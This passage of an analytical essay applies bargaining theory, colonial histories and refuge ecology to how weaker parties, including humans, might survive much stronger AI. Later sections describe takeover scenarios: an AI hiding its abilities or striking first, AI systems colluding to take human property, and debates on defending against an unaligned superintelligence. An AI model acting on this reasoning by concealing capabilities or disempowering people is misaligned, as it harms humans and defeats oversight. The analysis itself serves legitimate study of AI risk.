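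Fearon stresses that C measures the cost of war relative to the possible gains. A war that costs $3 billion uses up 3% of the value of a territory worth $100 billion, but only 0.3% of one worth $1 trillion. Land that nobody else wants is therefore safer, and a people can lose its protection when its land becomes more valuable, even if the armies stay the same. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota by treaty. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the government took the hills in 1877.

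The top of the range is the most that the strong would leave the weak rather than fight, but the weak may get much less. If a war would do the weak damage equal to 2%, q − c is below zero, and they would rather hand over everything than fight, provided they could live afterwards. A strong party that knows this can demand everything and expect to get it. The weak do better if the strong expect them to resist anyway. Fearon suggests that small groups such as the Finns and the Chechens have sometimes fought losing wars partly to show that they are hard to subjugate. People who expect to die whatever they do also have little to lose by resisting, so it is usually harder for the strong to take their lives than their land.

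### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had given up war long before anyone invaded them. Their Polynesian ancestors settled the islands around 1500. According to Moriori tradition, a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing, and from then on men who quarrelled fought with staffs and stopped when one of them bled. The islands had perhaps 2,000 people and no neighbours within reach, and the law seems to have kept the peace for centuries.

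In November 1835 a ship brought about 500 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes to the Chatham Islands, and a second voyage brought about 400 more. Other tribes with muskets had driven them from their homes in Taranaki, and they now had guns too. Many were ill after the crossing, and the Moriori fed and sheltered them. Once the Māori had recovered, they began walking across the islands to claim the land.

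The Moriori met at Te Awapātiki to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, because the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers by nearly two to one. Two elders, Tapata and Torea, answered that Nunuku's law was sacred and that they could not break it to save themselves. Those at the meeting decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands' resources.

By most accounts, the newcomers attacked before they had heard the offer. They killed between 200 and 300 people, enslaved the rest and forbade Moriori to marry one another. Many more died of disease, overwork and, as survivors described it, despair. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 in 1835 to 101 in 1862. The colonial government ended their slavery in 1863, but in 1870 its Native Land Court awarded more than 97% of the land to the conquerors. More than a thousand people now identify as Moriori. In 2020,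 Moriori signed a settlement with the New Zealand government that included an apology.

The Moriori might have lost a war too, since they had no guns and no experience of fighting one. In the bargaining model, however, they could have deterred conquest without being able to win, by making the newcomers' likely losses outweigh the value of the islands. Their best chance was probably in the first weeks, when half of the newcomers had not yet arrived and many of the others were sick. Even then they might have failed, because the newcomers had lost their own homes and would have accepted heavy losses for new ones. Because the Moriori refused to fight, the newcomers avoided most of those losses and had no reason to settle for a share.

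### Promises that the strong can break

A deal that both sides want can also fail because at least one side cannot bind itself to keep it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. The usual remedy is to threaten retaliation next time, but that doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

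A shift in power can create the same problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), one side is stronger today but expects to decline. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and the declining side would win with probability 60% now but only 45% from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect to get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the total. If it waits, the rising side could expect 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 from fighting and will accept no less, so the declining side can keep at most 0.505. Because that is less than 0.54, it fights now.

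If the declining side's chances fell only to 50%, waiting would leave it 0.55 and it would keep the peace. For parties that care about the distant future, Powell shows that the deal is sure to collapse if the shift in the chance of winning, Δ, satisfies

Δ > d / (1 − d)

where d is the share that war destroys. When war destroys a tenth, the limit is about 11 percentage points. A slow rise gives the two sides time to adjust their deal a little each year, but a large and sudden one does not.

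In this model, each side understands the other and neither wants a fight. The rising side would promise better terms to avoid an attack, but both sides know it will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger. A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for Leningrad's defence. Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

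People are stronger than AI today, but their relative power may be declining. If they expect AI to become stronger than they are, they have a reason to stop it while they still can, and a capable AI that expects them to try has a reason to hide its abilities or act first. Once AI is much stronger, its earlier promise to spare people adds nothing to q + C unless it cares about keeping its word or someone can punish it for breaking the promise.

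Powell also describes wars in which the strong side attacks to avoid the continuing cost of defence. Suppose that guarding against a weak neighbour costs 0.2% of the stake every year. If the strong party discounts the future by 5% a year, guarding forever costs the equivalent of 0.2 / 0.05 = 4% of the stake today, which is more than a war costing 3%. The strong party would then attack even if the neighbour owned nothing it wanted. A weak party that is slightly dangerous can therefore be less safe than a harmless one. The same logic underlies Soares's worry that an AI would kill people because they could build a rival to it. However, an AI that could guard against people for 0.1% a year would not have this reason to attack, because guarding forever would cost only 2%.

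### Raid or trade

The United States at first acquired most Native American land by treaty, and later took much of it by war. To explain the change, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, adapted tools that scholars had developed to explain legal disputes. People usually settle a lawsuit out of court because a trial costs both sides money, and wars over land are similar. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the condition for a deal as

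cost of fighting > gains from fighting + cost of negotiating

Negotiating is easier when a tribe has clear land rights that other tribes recognise. Fighting becomes easier when one side acquires better weapons, according to The American Conservative's account of the model.

The result also depends on who pays for the fighting. Suppose settlers could buy a valley for 20, or take it in a war that costs their side 30. If they have to fight the war themselves, they buy the valley. If an army paid for by distant taxpayers bears 25 of the 30, war costs the settlers only 5, so they ask the government for a war, even though it costs the country as a whole 10 more than buying the valley would. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that Anderson and McChesney add that a standing army creates professional soldiers who gain from war even when the population loses.

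Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises a comparison of the number of treaties and battles between the United States and Native Americans. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties in the next three decades. After the army expanded in the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, counts more than 1,500 army battles and skirmishes by the end of the century, with just over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. That is fewer than three per engagement, so fighting had become low-risk for the side that chose it.

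The pattern fits the argument about the army, but it also fits other explanations. The International Center for Law & Economics dates the change to about 1830. That is before the Mexican War of the 1840s, to which Reason traces the standing army, and well before 1865, the date the Independent Institute prefers. The number of settlers also grew throughout the period. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, so the fall to zero after that date reflects a change in the law as well as the burden of fighting.

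Candela and Geloso offer a better test of the idea that people fight less when they bear the cost. French colonists called Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now Atlantic Canada, for more than a century with almost no violence. France and Britain took turns claiming the region, but neither governed it much or sent soldiers to help the colonists, so the colonists would have had to do any fighting themselves. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and they campaigned against the Mohawks. The Acadian peace lasted until 1755, when the British deported most of the Acadians. This is only one case, and the Acadians farmed tidal marshes they had drained themselves, which probably reduced competition for land.

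### Treaties under threat

A count of treaties and battles like Anderson and McChesney's can also make relations look more peaceful than they were. It would record the removal of the Cherokee as one treaty and no battles. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the Southeast, against the wishes of the elected government and most of the people. Soldiers enforced it three years later, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokee died in the removal.

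Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, build such pressure into the model. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist, and then the settlers make an offer for the land. If the people refuse, war follows. The settlers use early violence to lower the price. In terms of the bargaining range, threats, disease and the loss of game animals reduce q and raise c, so the weak will accept less. A peaceful sale may therefore result from earlier violence. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested the effect of force on treaty terms and likewise concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less.

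The government also kept out other buyers. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court ruled that private citizens could not buy land directly from Native American nations, which left the United States as almost the only buyer. By contrast, in a model by Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, settlers use less violence and pay more when outside activists make resistance easier.

### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

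For about sixty years, two powerful neighbours competed for the support of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, a union of five and later six nations in what is now New York State. New France lay to the north and the English colonies to the south and east, and the routes between the Hudson River and the Great Lakes ran through Haudenosaunee country.

The confederacy adopted this policy after nearly losing a war. In the 1690s, French armies burned several of its towns, and by colonial estimates the number of its warriors fell by about half. In the summer of 1701, Haudenosaunee leaders in Montreal made peace with France and its Native allies and promised to stay neutral in any war between France and England. In Albany that summer, other Haudenosaunee leaders placed a huge area of western hunting grounds, much of which they did not control, under the English king's protection. Each empire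 now had a reason to keep the confederacy from joining the other.

Suppose a weak party's support would raise either rival's chance of winning a war by 5 percentage points. If the stake is 100, that support is worth 5 to each rival, and each would also give something up to keep the other from getting it. Britain and France both gave the Haudenosaunee guns, powder and cloth, sent blacksmiths to mend their tools, and competed for their furs. The Haudenosaunee nations did not always agree on policy, and many Mohawks leaned towards the British while many Senecas leaned towards the French. This probably helped keep both empires competing for their support.

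Weaker peoples suffered some of the harm. In July 1754 the Haudenosaunee sold Pennsylvania a large area of western land, which angered many other Native people and drove them to the French side in the war that followed, according to *George Rogers Clark*.

As Britain began winning that war, many Haudenosaunee warriors joined it and helped to capture Fort Niagara in 1759. Montreal surrendered the next year, and in 1763 France gave up Canada. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, had already cut back the gifts, since he no longer had to compete with France for Native support. Some Senecas then joined a wider Native uprising, and Britain restored many of the gifts and forbade settlement west of the Appalachians. With France gone as a rival to Britain, the Haudenosaunee had to rely on the money and lives that Britain would lose by fighting them.

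During the American Revolution, two powers again competed for Haudenosaunee support, but the war also split the confederacy. Most of the nations sided mainly with Britain, while most Oneidas and Tuscaroras sided with the Americans. In 1779 an American army burned more than forty Haudenosaunee towns and their crops. Britain's peace treaty in 1783 did not mention its Haudenosaunee allies, and the next year American commissioners took hostages to force them to give up land. Terms improved briefly in 1794, when the United States was fighting other Native nations in Ohio and British troops still held Fort Niagara. A new treaty that year returned some land to the Senecas. The British left the fort in 1796, and within a few decades the confederacy had lost most of its land in New York.

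The Haudenosaunee survived as peoples, and their council still meets. Balancing had protected their land and independence for longer than their own strength probably could have, but it depended on a rivalry they could not sustain alone.

### The deaths of states

Being between two rivals is often dangerous. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied when countries disappear. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, 50 of them violently. Buffer states, which lay between two rivals, were especially likely to die.

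The explanation is another commitment problem. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer independent, but neither can trust the other to do so, and whoever seizes it first gains land and a better position for the next war. The Haudenosaunee had some protection because they were hard to conquer and far from Paris and London, while a small state on a flat plain between two large armies has much less. So rivals help a weak party when both would rather pay for its support than seize it, but endanger it when each fears the other will seize it first.

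Violent state death became rare after 1945. The clearest cases since then are South Vietnam in 1975 and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and a US-led coalition restored in 1991. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. Nuclear weapons and the growing difficulty of ruling a hostile population may also have contributed, and these causes are hard to separate in the data. But many surviving states were far too weak to defend themselves, so something other than their own armies was protecting them.

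The norm protects borders better than it protects self-rule. Fazal found that powerful states continued to overthrow foreign governments and install friendlier ones after they had mostly stopped annexing territory. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a strong state may still attempt conquest when it expects a quick victory. When a state dies, most of its people usually live on under a new ruler, so these figures are evidence about independence more than about bare survival.

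### Sharing a law with the strong

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that law could also protect people from machines far more capable than they are. He compares the situation to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property, so the neighbours' other values matter much less. Hanson thinks that if AI systems kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people, people could live comfortably on their investments, however strange the machines' goals were.

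Retired people's savings show why a shared law might protect the weak. Younger people could easily overpower the old and divide up their money, but the same law protects everyone's savings, and a government that seized pensioners' accounts would make other savers nervous. Suppose that people own 1% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. Seizing the human share would gain the AI systems that 1%, but it could also make them trust one another less. If a general fight among them would destroy 20% of all wealth, they lose on balance when the seizure raises the risk of that fight by more than 5 percentage points. If people own only 0.01%, a rise of more than 0.05 points is enough, so owning very little can make the weak safer under a shared law.

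But the strong may be able to write rules that exclude the weak. If AI systems agreed to respect one another's property and nobody else's, they could take everything people own without giving any AI reason to fear for its own property. Settlers in the United States had secure titles and working courts among themselves, while *Johnson v. M'Intosh* gave Native American nations a much weaker kind of right. The Native Land Court followed its own rules when it gave the Moriori's islands to their conquerors. Nunuku's law had the opposite fault, because it bound the Moriori even when they faced people who had never accepted it.

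Pensioners are also protected because they vote, because they have children and grandchildren, and because today's workers expect to grow old, whereas no AI will expect to become human. The law is more likely to cover people if there is no obvious place to draw the line between those it protects and those it doesn't. For example, if AI systems vary greatly in strength, the weaker ones may oppose a rule that lets the strong take from the weak, because they could be next. If people and AI systems own companies jointly, it is also harder to rob one group without robbing the other.

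### Legal rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that people give AI systems legal rights while people still make the law. They start from human-level AI that can carry out long-term plans to pursue goals people do not want. They argue that, by default, people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does.

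Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Both therefore attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations already can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains would far exceed those from war. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 7, a side that expects peace no longer gains by attacking, since 7 is more than 5. But a side that expects an attack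 still does better by attacking, because 1 is more than 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

Courts could help with part of that problem. A company might break a promise to pay an AI for its work, but a judge could make the company pay, and the AI would then have less reason to take what it wants by force. This makes people's promises more believable, but it adds much less credibility to the AI's promises once the AI could ignore the court.

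The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at everything, the gains from trading with people may fall below the value of their land and energy, for the same reasons that people stopped using most horses for work. The right to own property would also shift power, since an AI could save its earnings and buy more computers. Both sides could adjust if its power grew slowly, but if it grew quickly, people might face Powell's choice between attacking early and accepting whatever terms the AI later offered. The argument is therefore strongest while people and AI systems have roughly similar power and can still hurt each other.

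### Strong protectors

People might not have to rely on a hostile AI's restraint if friendlier systems could overpower it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this case in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), under the heading "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence". He argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. With them it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated.

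Barak roughly measures intelligence by computing power and divides its uses into attack, defence and everything else. Societies now stay fairly safe because they spend much more on police, armies and other defences than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks. More intelligence helps both sides, so Barak expects the balance to hold as long as defenders keep a large enough lead. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult, which would make it extremely hard to kill everyone. Barak accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity if it wanted to.

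North Korea is another weak state that survives beside stronger enemies. Those enemies could almost certainly defeat it, but its weapons could kill a great many people first. A contained but hostile AI might protect itself in the same way, so Barak's world could include a lasting threat that nobody dares to remove.

One critic of Barak objected that defenders would have to succeed against every new weapon. If AI produces a century of progress in five years, it may produce many lethal technologies, and failing to defend against even one could be catastrophic. Defenders could have good odds against each technology but poor odds against all of them together, as with the conditions that people need to stay alive. Barak answered that this seems to assume attackers have an infinite advantage, and that defenders should be able to keep a hostile AI at bay if they dominate it as the United States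 dominates North Korea. The critic replied that a finite disadvantage can still be too large. For example, nobody in 1825 could have deflected an asteroid, although deflecting one is possible in principle.

The disagreement is partly about time. A big lead in computing power helps defenders only if they can turn it into vaccines, shelters or patched software before an attack, and some of these take months to make and distribute once designed. Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied, thought people could potentially win a war even against a rogue AI substantially more capable than them. Victory could still leave people much worse off, for example if they had to live in sealed buildings to escape engineered diseases.

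Another commenter doubted that good systems would be there to help. Human populations are varied, but the most powerful AI could copy itself onto most of the world's computers, and if developers fail to align one system, others may be misaligned for the same reason. Someone else replied that different companies would probably produce systems with different values. That would make it less likely that every system fails in the same way, but those values might still be unfriendly.

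If none of the strongest systems care about people, rivalry between them protects people only while they compete for human support or fear what they would lose by seizing what humans own. The systems could also make a deal with one another. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, and Poland lay between them. In 1772 they avoided a war over the balance of power by each taking a piece of Poland, and by 1795 they had divided up the rest.

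## Separate territories and refuges

A weaker group can also survive in a refuge, which is a place or way of life that the stronger group does not enter or use. A refuge reduces competition between the two groups, which helps to meet Chesson's condition, and it can also keep out hunters, soldiers and diseases.

### How a refuge supplies other places

A refuge can sustain a population far outside its borders. The ecologist Ronald Pulliam explained how in *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation* (1988). In a "source", births exceed deaths and the surplus animals move away. In a "sink", deaths exceed births, so the population would die out without newcomers.

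Suppose 1,000 animals in a refuge produce a surplus of 5% a year, and all 50 surplus animals move to a valley where hunting makes deaths exceed births by 20% a year. The valley's population, N, settles where its yearly loss equals the number of arrivals:

0.20 × N = 50, so N = 250

The valley's population depends on animals arriving from the refuge. If farmers clear half of the refuge, the valley's population also falls by half, even though nothing in the valley has changed. If deaths in the valley exceed births by only 2% a year, 50 arrivals a year support 2,500 animals there, far more than live in the refuge. Someone who counted them might conclude that the valley was their stronghold and build on the refuge that supplies it.

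Some apparent sinks can support a smaller population without newcomers. When a late frost killed the plants that a large population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies lived on, nearby patches stopped receiving newcomers. The butterflies in those patches, which had looked like sinks, survived in lower numbers.

### How much a small refuge saves

Ecologists often estimate how many species a piece of habitat can hold with the species-area rule:

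S = cA^z

Here S is the number of species, A is the area, c depends on the region and the kind of life, and z measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. If z is 0.25 and people keep 10% of a habitat, the share of species that remains is

0.10^0.25 ≈ 0.56

If the species-area exponent, z, is 0.25, keeping a tenth of the land saves about 56% of the species. The rest are harder to save, and keeping 90% of all species would take about 66% of the habitat. Keeping a tenth of the land saves 71% of species if z is 0.15, but only 45% if z is 0.35.

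The 56% is an average over many species, so a particular species' chance of survival may be higher or lower. A beetle may need only a few trees, while a wolf pack needs hundreds of square kilometres. Some of the losses may come much later, a delay known as extinction debt. The calculation also assumes that the species can't use the other 90% of the land, which is often wrong for large carnivores.

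### Wolves and bears among people

Conservationists disagree about whether large carnivores need land of their own. *Recovery of large carnivores in Europe’s modern human-dominated landscapes* (Chapron, Kaczensky and colleagues, 2014) compared keeping people and predators apart, mostly through parks and wilderness, with letting them share land. It compiled records of bears, wolves, lynx and wolverines from every country in mainland Europe except Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

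In Europe, at least one of four large carnivore species lived permanently on about a third of the land, largely outside protected areas. There were about 17,000 bears, 12,000 wolves, 9,000 lynx and 1,250 wolverines, and none of the medium-sized or large populations was shrinking. Areas with wolves averaged 37 people per square kilometre. Europe had twice as many wolves as the contiguous United States, on about half as much land. Most European parks are too small for even a few breeding groups, so Chapron and colleagues conclude that strictly separating large carnivores from people would have left Europe with hardly any of them.

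The study attributes the recovery partly to law. All the countries it covers belong to the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty, and European Union members must also follow the EU's Habitats Directive. But over the same decades, many people also left the countryside, farmland went out of use, and wolves' wild prey became common again. Herders kept or revived guard dogs and night pens, and some put up electric fences. The study cannot show how much each change contributed, but it shows that legal protection was not always enough. Poachers slowed the recovery of wolves in Scandinavia and wiped out a reintroduced bear population in Austria.

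Wolves have since become more common. Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimate that there were at least 21,500 by 2022, an increase of 58% over a decade. The two totals suggest a larger increase, but the newer one includes some countries that the earlier one left out, such as Ukraine. Wolves kill about 56,000 of the EU's 279 million domestic animals a year. Compensation costs governments €17 million a year, or about 4 cents for each person in the EU. That is very little to pay for tolerating a predator, although a farmer who loses a flock bears much more of the burden than someone in a city.

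The protection also depends on politics. In December 2024, the Bern Convention's committee voted to move the wolf from its list of "strictly protected" species to its list of "protected" ones, according to the EU's new directive on EUR-Lex. The EU gave final approval to the same change in its own law in June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves new protection status of wolf under Habitats Directive* (2025). Under the new rules, countries must still keep their wolves in a healthy state and may protect them more strictly, according to the European Parliament's *Wolves*. Countries disagree on how many wolves that requires. *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the European Commission has again criticised Sweden's target as too low and also questions the new figure of 220 wolves.

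Research on grizzly bears in western Canada seems to support separating bears from people. In *The ecology of human–carnivore coexistence*, Lamb, Ford and colleagues (2020) combined 41 years of data on 2,669 bears in and around British Columbia. They used tracking collars and genetic samples to study the bears' movements, births and deaths, and compared these with a satellite-based index of human influence that runs from 0 to 64. Deaths exceeded births wherever the index was above 12. For each additional point, another 1% to 2% of the population had to be replaced each year by bears from elsewhere to keep numbers stable.

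Bears near people survived partly by becoming more active at night. Their refuge was the hours when people were asleep, because they did not learn to avoid the places people used. From the age of three, their night-time activity rose by 2% to 3% a year, and so did their chance of surviving each year. But in a typical rural area, a bear needed about 14 years to become as safe as an adult in the wilderness, and only about 1 in 30 lived that long, compared with 1 in 5 in the wilderness.

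The Elk Valley, in the Canadian Rockies, is one such sink. Knowable Magazine's *Getting along with grizzly bears* reports that its bear population is stable only because about seven bears a year arrive from neighbouring areas. Official records would have missed more than half of the deaths that Lamb's team found using collars, so a government relying on those records and a steady population count could easily think the valley's bears were safe. In UBC Okanagan News' *Grizzlies change habits to coexist with people* (2020), Lamb warns that the arrangement might collapse if British Columbia's human population doubled or half its wilderness disappeared.

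The European and Canadian findings are compatible. Europe's wolf population is growing, so births exceed deaths across the continent as a whole, even if some districts are sinks. A forest beside a village can be a source if people there rarely shoot wolves. But small populations that receive no newcomers are in danger even when the species is thriving. The only European wolf population to die out in recent years was a small, isolated one in southern Spain.

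### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese are perhaps the best-known people whose refuge has lasted. They live on North Sentinel Island, a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in India's Andaman archipelago. Outsiders' guesses at their number range from a few dozen to a few hundred. The Sentinelese have often attacked people who land. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to contact them, an incident mentioned in Latin America Bureau's *Profit seeking threatens to wipe out the world’s last uncontacted tribes*.

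The Sentinelese can use their bows to make landing dangerous for individuals, but they could not stop an army. India's restraint protects them from such an attack. India stopped its own attempts to make friendly contact in the 1990s, forbids boats to come within five nautical miles of their island, and did not punish anyone for the missionary's death.

Britain wanted land on Great Andaman for a prison colony, which it founded in 1858 beside the natural harbour at Port Blair. Several thousand Great Andamanese lived on the islands at the time, and after a century of epidemics, violence and lost land only about 20 remained. North Sentinel, home of the Sentinelese, has reefs and no good harbour, so the British had much less reason to settle it. Comparing two islands is not enough to separate the effect of the harbour from the effect of the Sentinelese fighting off outsiders. The Sentinelese have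 no relatives elsewhere who could resettle the island, so a single severe epidemic could still wipe them out.

### The uplands of Southeast Asia

Much larger groups have also used difficult terrain as a refuge. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott wrote about Zomia, an upland region about the size of western Europe that runs from Vietnam's Central Highlands to northeastern India. Scott argued that many of its peoples descended from people who had left the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labour, slavery and war. Many scholars had previously seen them as leftovers from an earlier stage of history.

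The kingdoms lived on rice from flooded fields, which ripened at a known time in places where officials could count it. Hill people moved their fields every few years and grew some crops underground, such as cassava. Soldiers can carry off a barn full of rice in a day but have to dig up cassava one plant at a time. Scott thought hill people had chosen these crops and their loose leadership partly because both made a community hard to tax or rule.

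Steep ground also protected them. Suppose an ox-cart carries 480 kilograms of grain, and the driver and animals eat 12 kilograms of it a day. The load lasts 40 days, so if it has to feed them both ways, the cart can collect tax grain from at most 20 days away, and at that distance it delivers nothing. The limit is 400 kilometres on a plain, at 20 kilometres a day, but only 100 in the hills, at 5 kilometres a day. A family that moved into the hills could therefore get out of a king's reach without going very far.

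Some scholars think Scott exaggerated the role of escape. The historian Victor Lieberman argued in 2010 that Scott underrated how much the physical environment shaped life in the hills, and so saw too much political purpose in how people lived there. Moving one's fields makes sense on poor, steep soil even where there is no state to avoid. The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson objected that upland people often sought trade and alliances with lowland rulers. These criticisms weaken the claim that hill people designed their way of life to avoid the state, but have less force against the claim that ruling the hills cost more than it brought in.

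Scott limited his argument to the period before about 1950 because by then roads, aircraft and telephones had made the hills much easier to govern. The land also became more valuable. After 1975, Vietnam's government moved large numbers of lowlanders into the Central Highlands, where coffee became a major crop. The Indigenous peoples are now a minority there.

### Uncontacted peoples today

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups, including the Sentinelese. About 95% live in the Amazon, 124 of them in Brazil. Uncontacted peoples know that outsiders exist and avoid them, often because of earlier violence. Some leave crossed spears on their hunting paths as a warning.

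The report lists logging as the most common danger. Mining threatens more than 40% of the groups, drug traffickers more than 30% and farming businesses more than 20%. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six. Government-backed projects such as dams, roads and railways directly threaten at least 38 groups.

Survival International is a campaigning organisation, and outsiders cannot check its estimates by visiting. To include a group, it required either well-tested accounts from at least two direct sources or evidence that the government had verified. It followed each country's own way of counting, so eight Yanomami groups in Brazil count as eight, while possibly five in Venezuela count as one. The total would be higher if every country counted as Brazil does. The assessments of danger depend more on judgment than the count does. Survival International also puts the death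 rate from disease after contact in the Brazilian Amazon at typically more than 80%. Based on the records that Walker and colleagues compiled, it would take about eight epidemics of median severity to kill that many people, even if the population never recovered between them, so the figure fits repeated epidemics better than a single typical one.

International law already forbids outsiders to work on these peoples' land, because they cannot give consent without contact. The harder problem is stopping individuals. Suppose 1,000 loggers, miners and smugglers work near a territory, and each has a 99.5% chance of staying out in a given year. The chance that all of them stay out is

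0.995^1000 ≈ 0.007

On average, five outsiders enter each year, and one may be enough to bring influenza. A refuge can therefore fail even if the government and nearly everyone else respect it. Survival International wants governments to pay for guard posts and patrols, and some Indigenous neighbours already patrol the forest themselves. In Brazil, members of the Guajajara people guard land they share with uncontacted Awá, and attackers have killed several of these guards.

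### The Black Hills after gold

When a refuge becomes more valuable, more people try to enter it and the government has less reason to stop them. Both happened in the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota. In 1868, when few Americans wanted the hills, a treaty barred outsiders from settling there without permission. It also said that the Lakota and their allies could give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed.

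In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led about 1,000 men into the Black Hills, and prospectors travelling with the column found gold. Miners followed, and although the army removed many at first, others kept coming. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, and the Lakota refused. That November, President Ulysses Grant privately decided that the army would no longer keep miners out. He also ordered Lakota living outside the government's agencies to report to one by the end of January, and the army attacked those who did not.

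The Lakota and Cheyenne destroyed much of Custer's regiment at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but they still lost the Black Hills. By then perhaps 10,000 miners and other settlers had moved in. The Lakota at the agencies had come to depend on government food as the buffalo disappeared, and Congress cut it off to make them give up the land. Only about a tenth of the men signed the agreement, but Congress took the hills anyway in 1877. One mine there later produced about 40 million ounces of gold.

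In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $17 million, plus a century of interest, to the Lakota and their allies. They refused the money because they want the land back, and the untouched fund has grown to more than $1 billion. The courts could award compensation for the broken promise a century later, but in the 1870s nobody with enough power to keep the miners out wanted to do so.

### Whether Earth could be a refuge

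People sometimes hope that powerful AI systems will expand into space and leave Earth to humans. Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light, and asteroids contain plenty of metal. Judging by the earlier cases, the arrangement would be most likely to last if Earth were worth little to the AI systems, if entering it had some drawback for them, if someone stopped individual systems from entering anyway, and if enough people were alive to recover from disasters.

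An AI could leave Earth with little energy compared with what humanity uses. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, so lifting a million tonnes, about 2,400 times the mass of the International Space Station, takes at least 6.3 × 10^16 joules. Humanity uses that much in less than an hour. Even if launches wasted 95% of their energy, the total would be less than humanity uses in a day. Nobody knows how much equipment a self-expanding industry in space would need, but an AI could plausibly send a great deal without using up the planet.

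But AI systems would start on Earth. Their computers, power stations and mines would already be here, so at first Earth would be the most valuable place they could reach, and they would need no resources to get there. For years, expanding on the ground might also be faster than building in space. If the systems kept growing here, their waste heat could make the planet too hot for people before the systems moved their industry off Earth.

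Wolves returned to Europe's countryside partly because people had left for better livings elsewhere, which offers some hope. But people had killed wolves for centuries before that, and wolves could return to Germany because some had survived in Poland and could walk back. People have no second population that could resettle Earth, so a later withdrawal by the AI systems would help only if enough people survived until then.

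If only one person in a thousand survived, there would still be 8 million people, far more than in any of the threatened peoples described here, though the survivors would also need air, food and water. Keeping every AI system away from Earth might be harder. Gravity makes it hard to leave Earth but does little to stop anything from coming back, and if thousands of independent systems were in space, the separation would fail if even one returned for Earth's oceans or metals. The others might stop it if they had agreed to leave Earth alone and were willing to enforce the agreement. Otherwise, people would have to defend the planet themselves.

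## How much concern for the weak is enough

A powerful enough AI would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, because Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault had at the time.

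Bernard Arnault would not notice the loss of $77, but he doesn't send that sum to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors and would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit. The gap would let through less than a billionth of the sun's light, but an AI with no interest in people would get nothing in return and could use that light for something it wanted.

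Yudkowsky aims the comparison at an argument he says is common among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The comparison refutes this, because a low price is no reason to buy something useless. It does not show that an AI would have no interest in people. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted to, and that nearly everything depends on whether he wants to. He argues separately that nobody knows how to make an AI want people to live.

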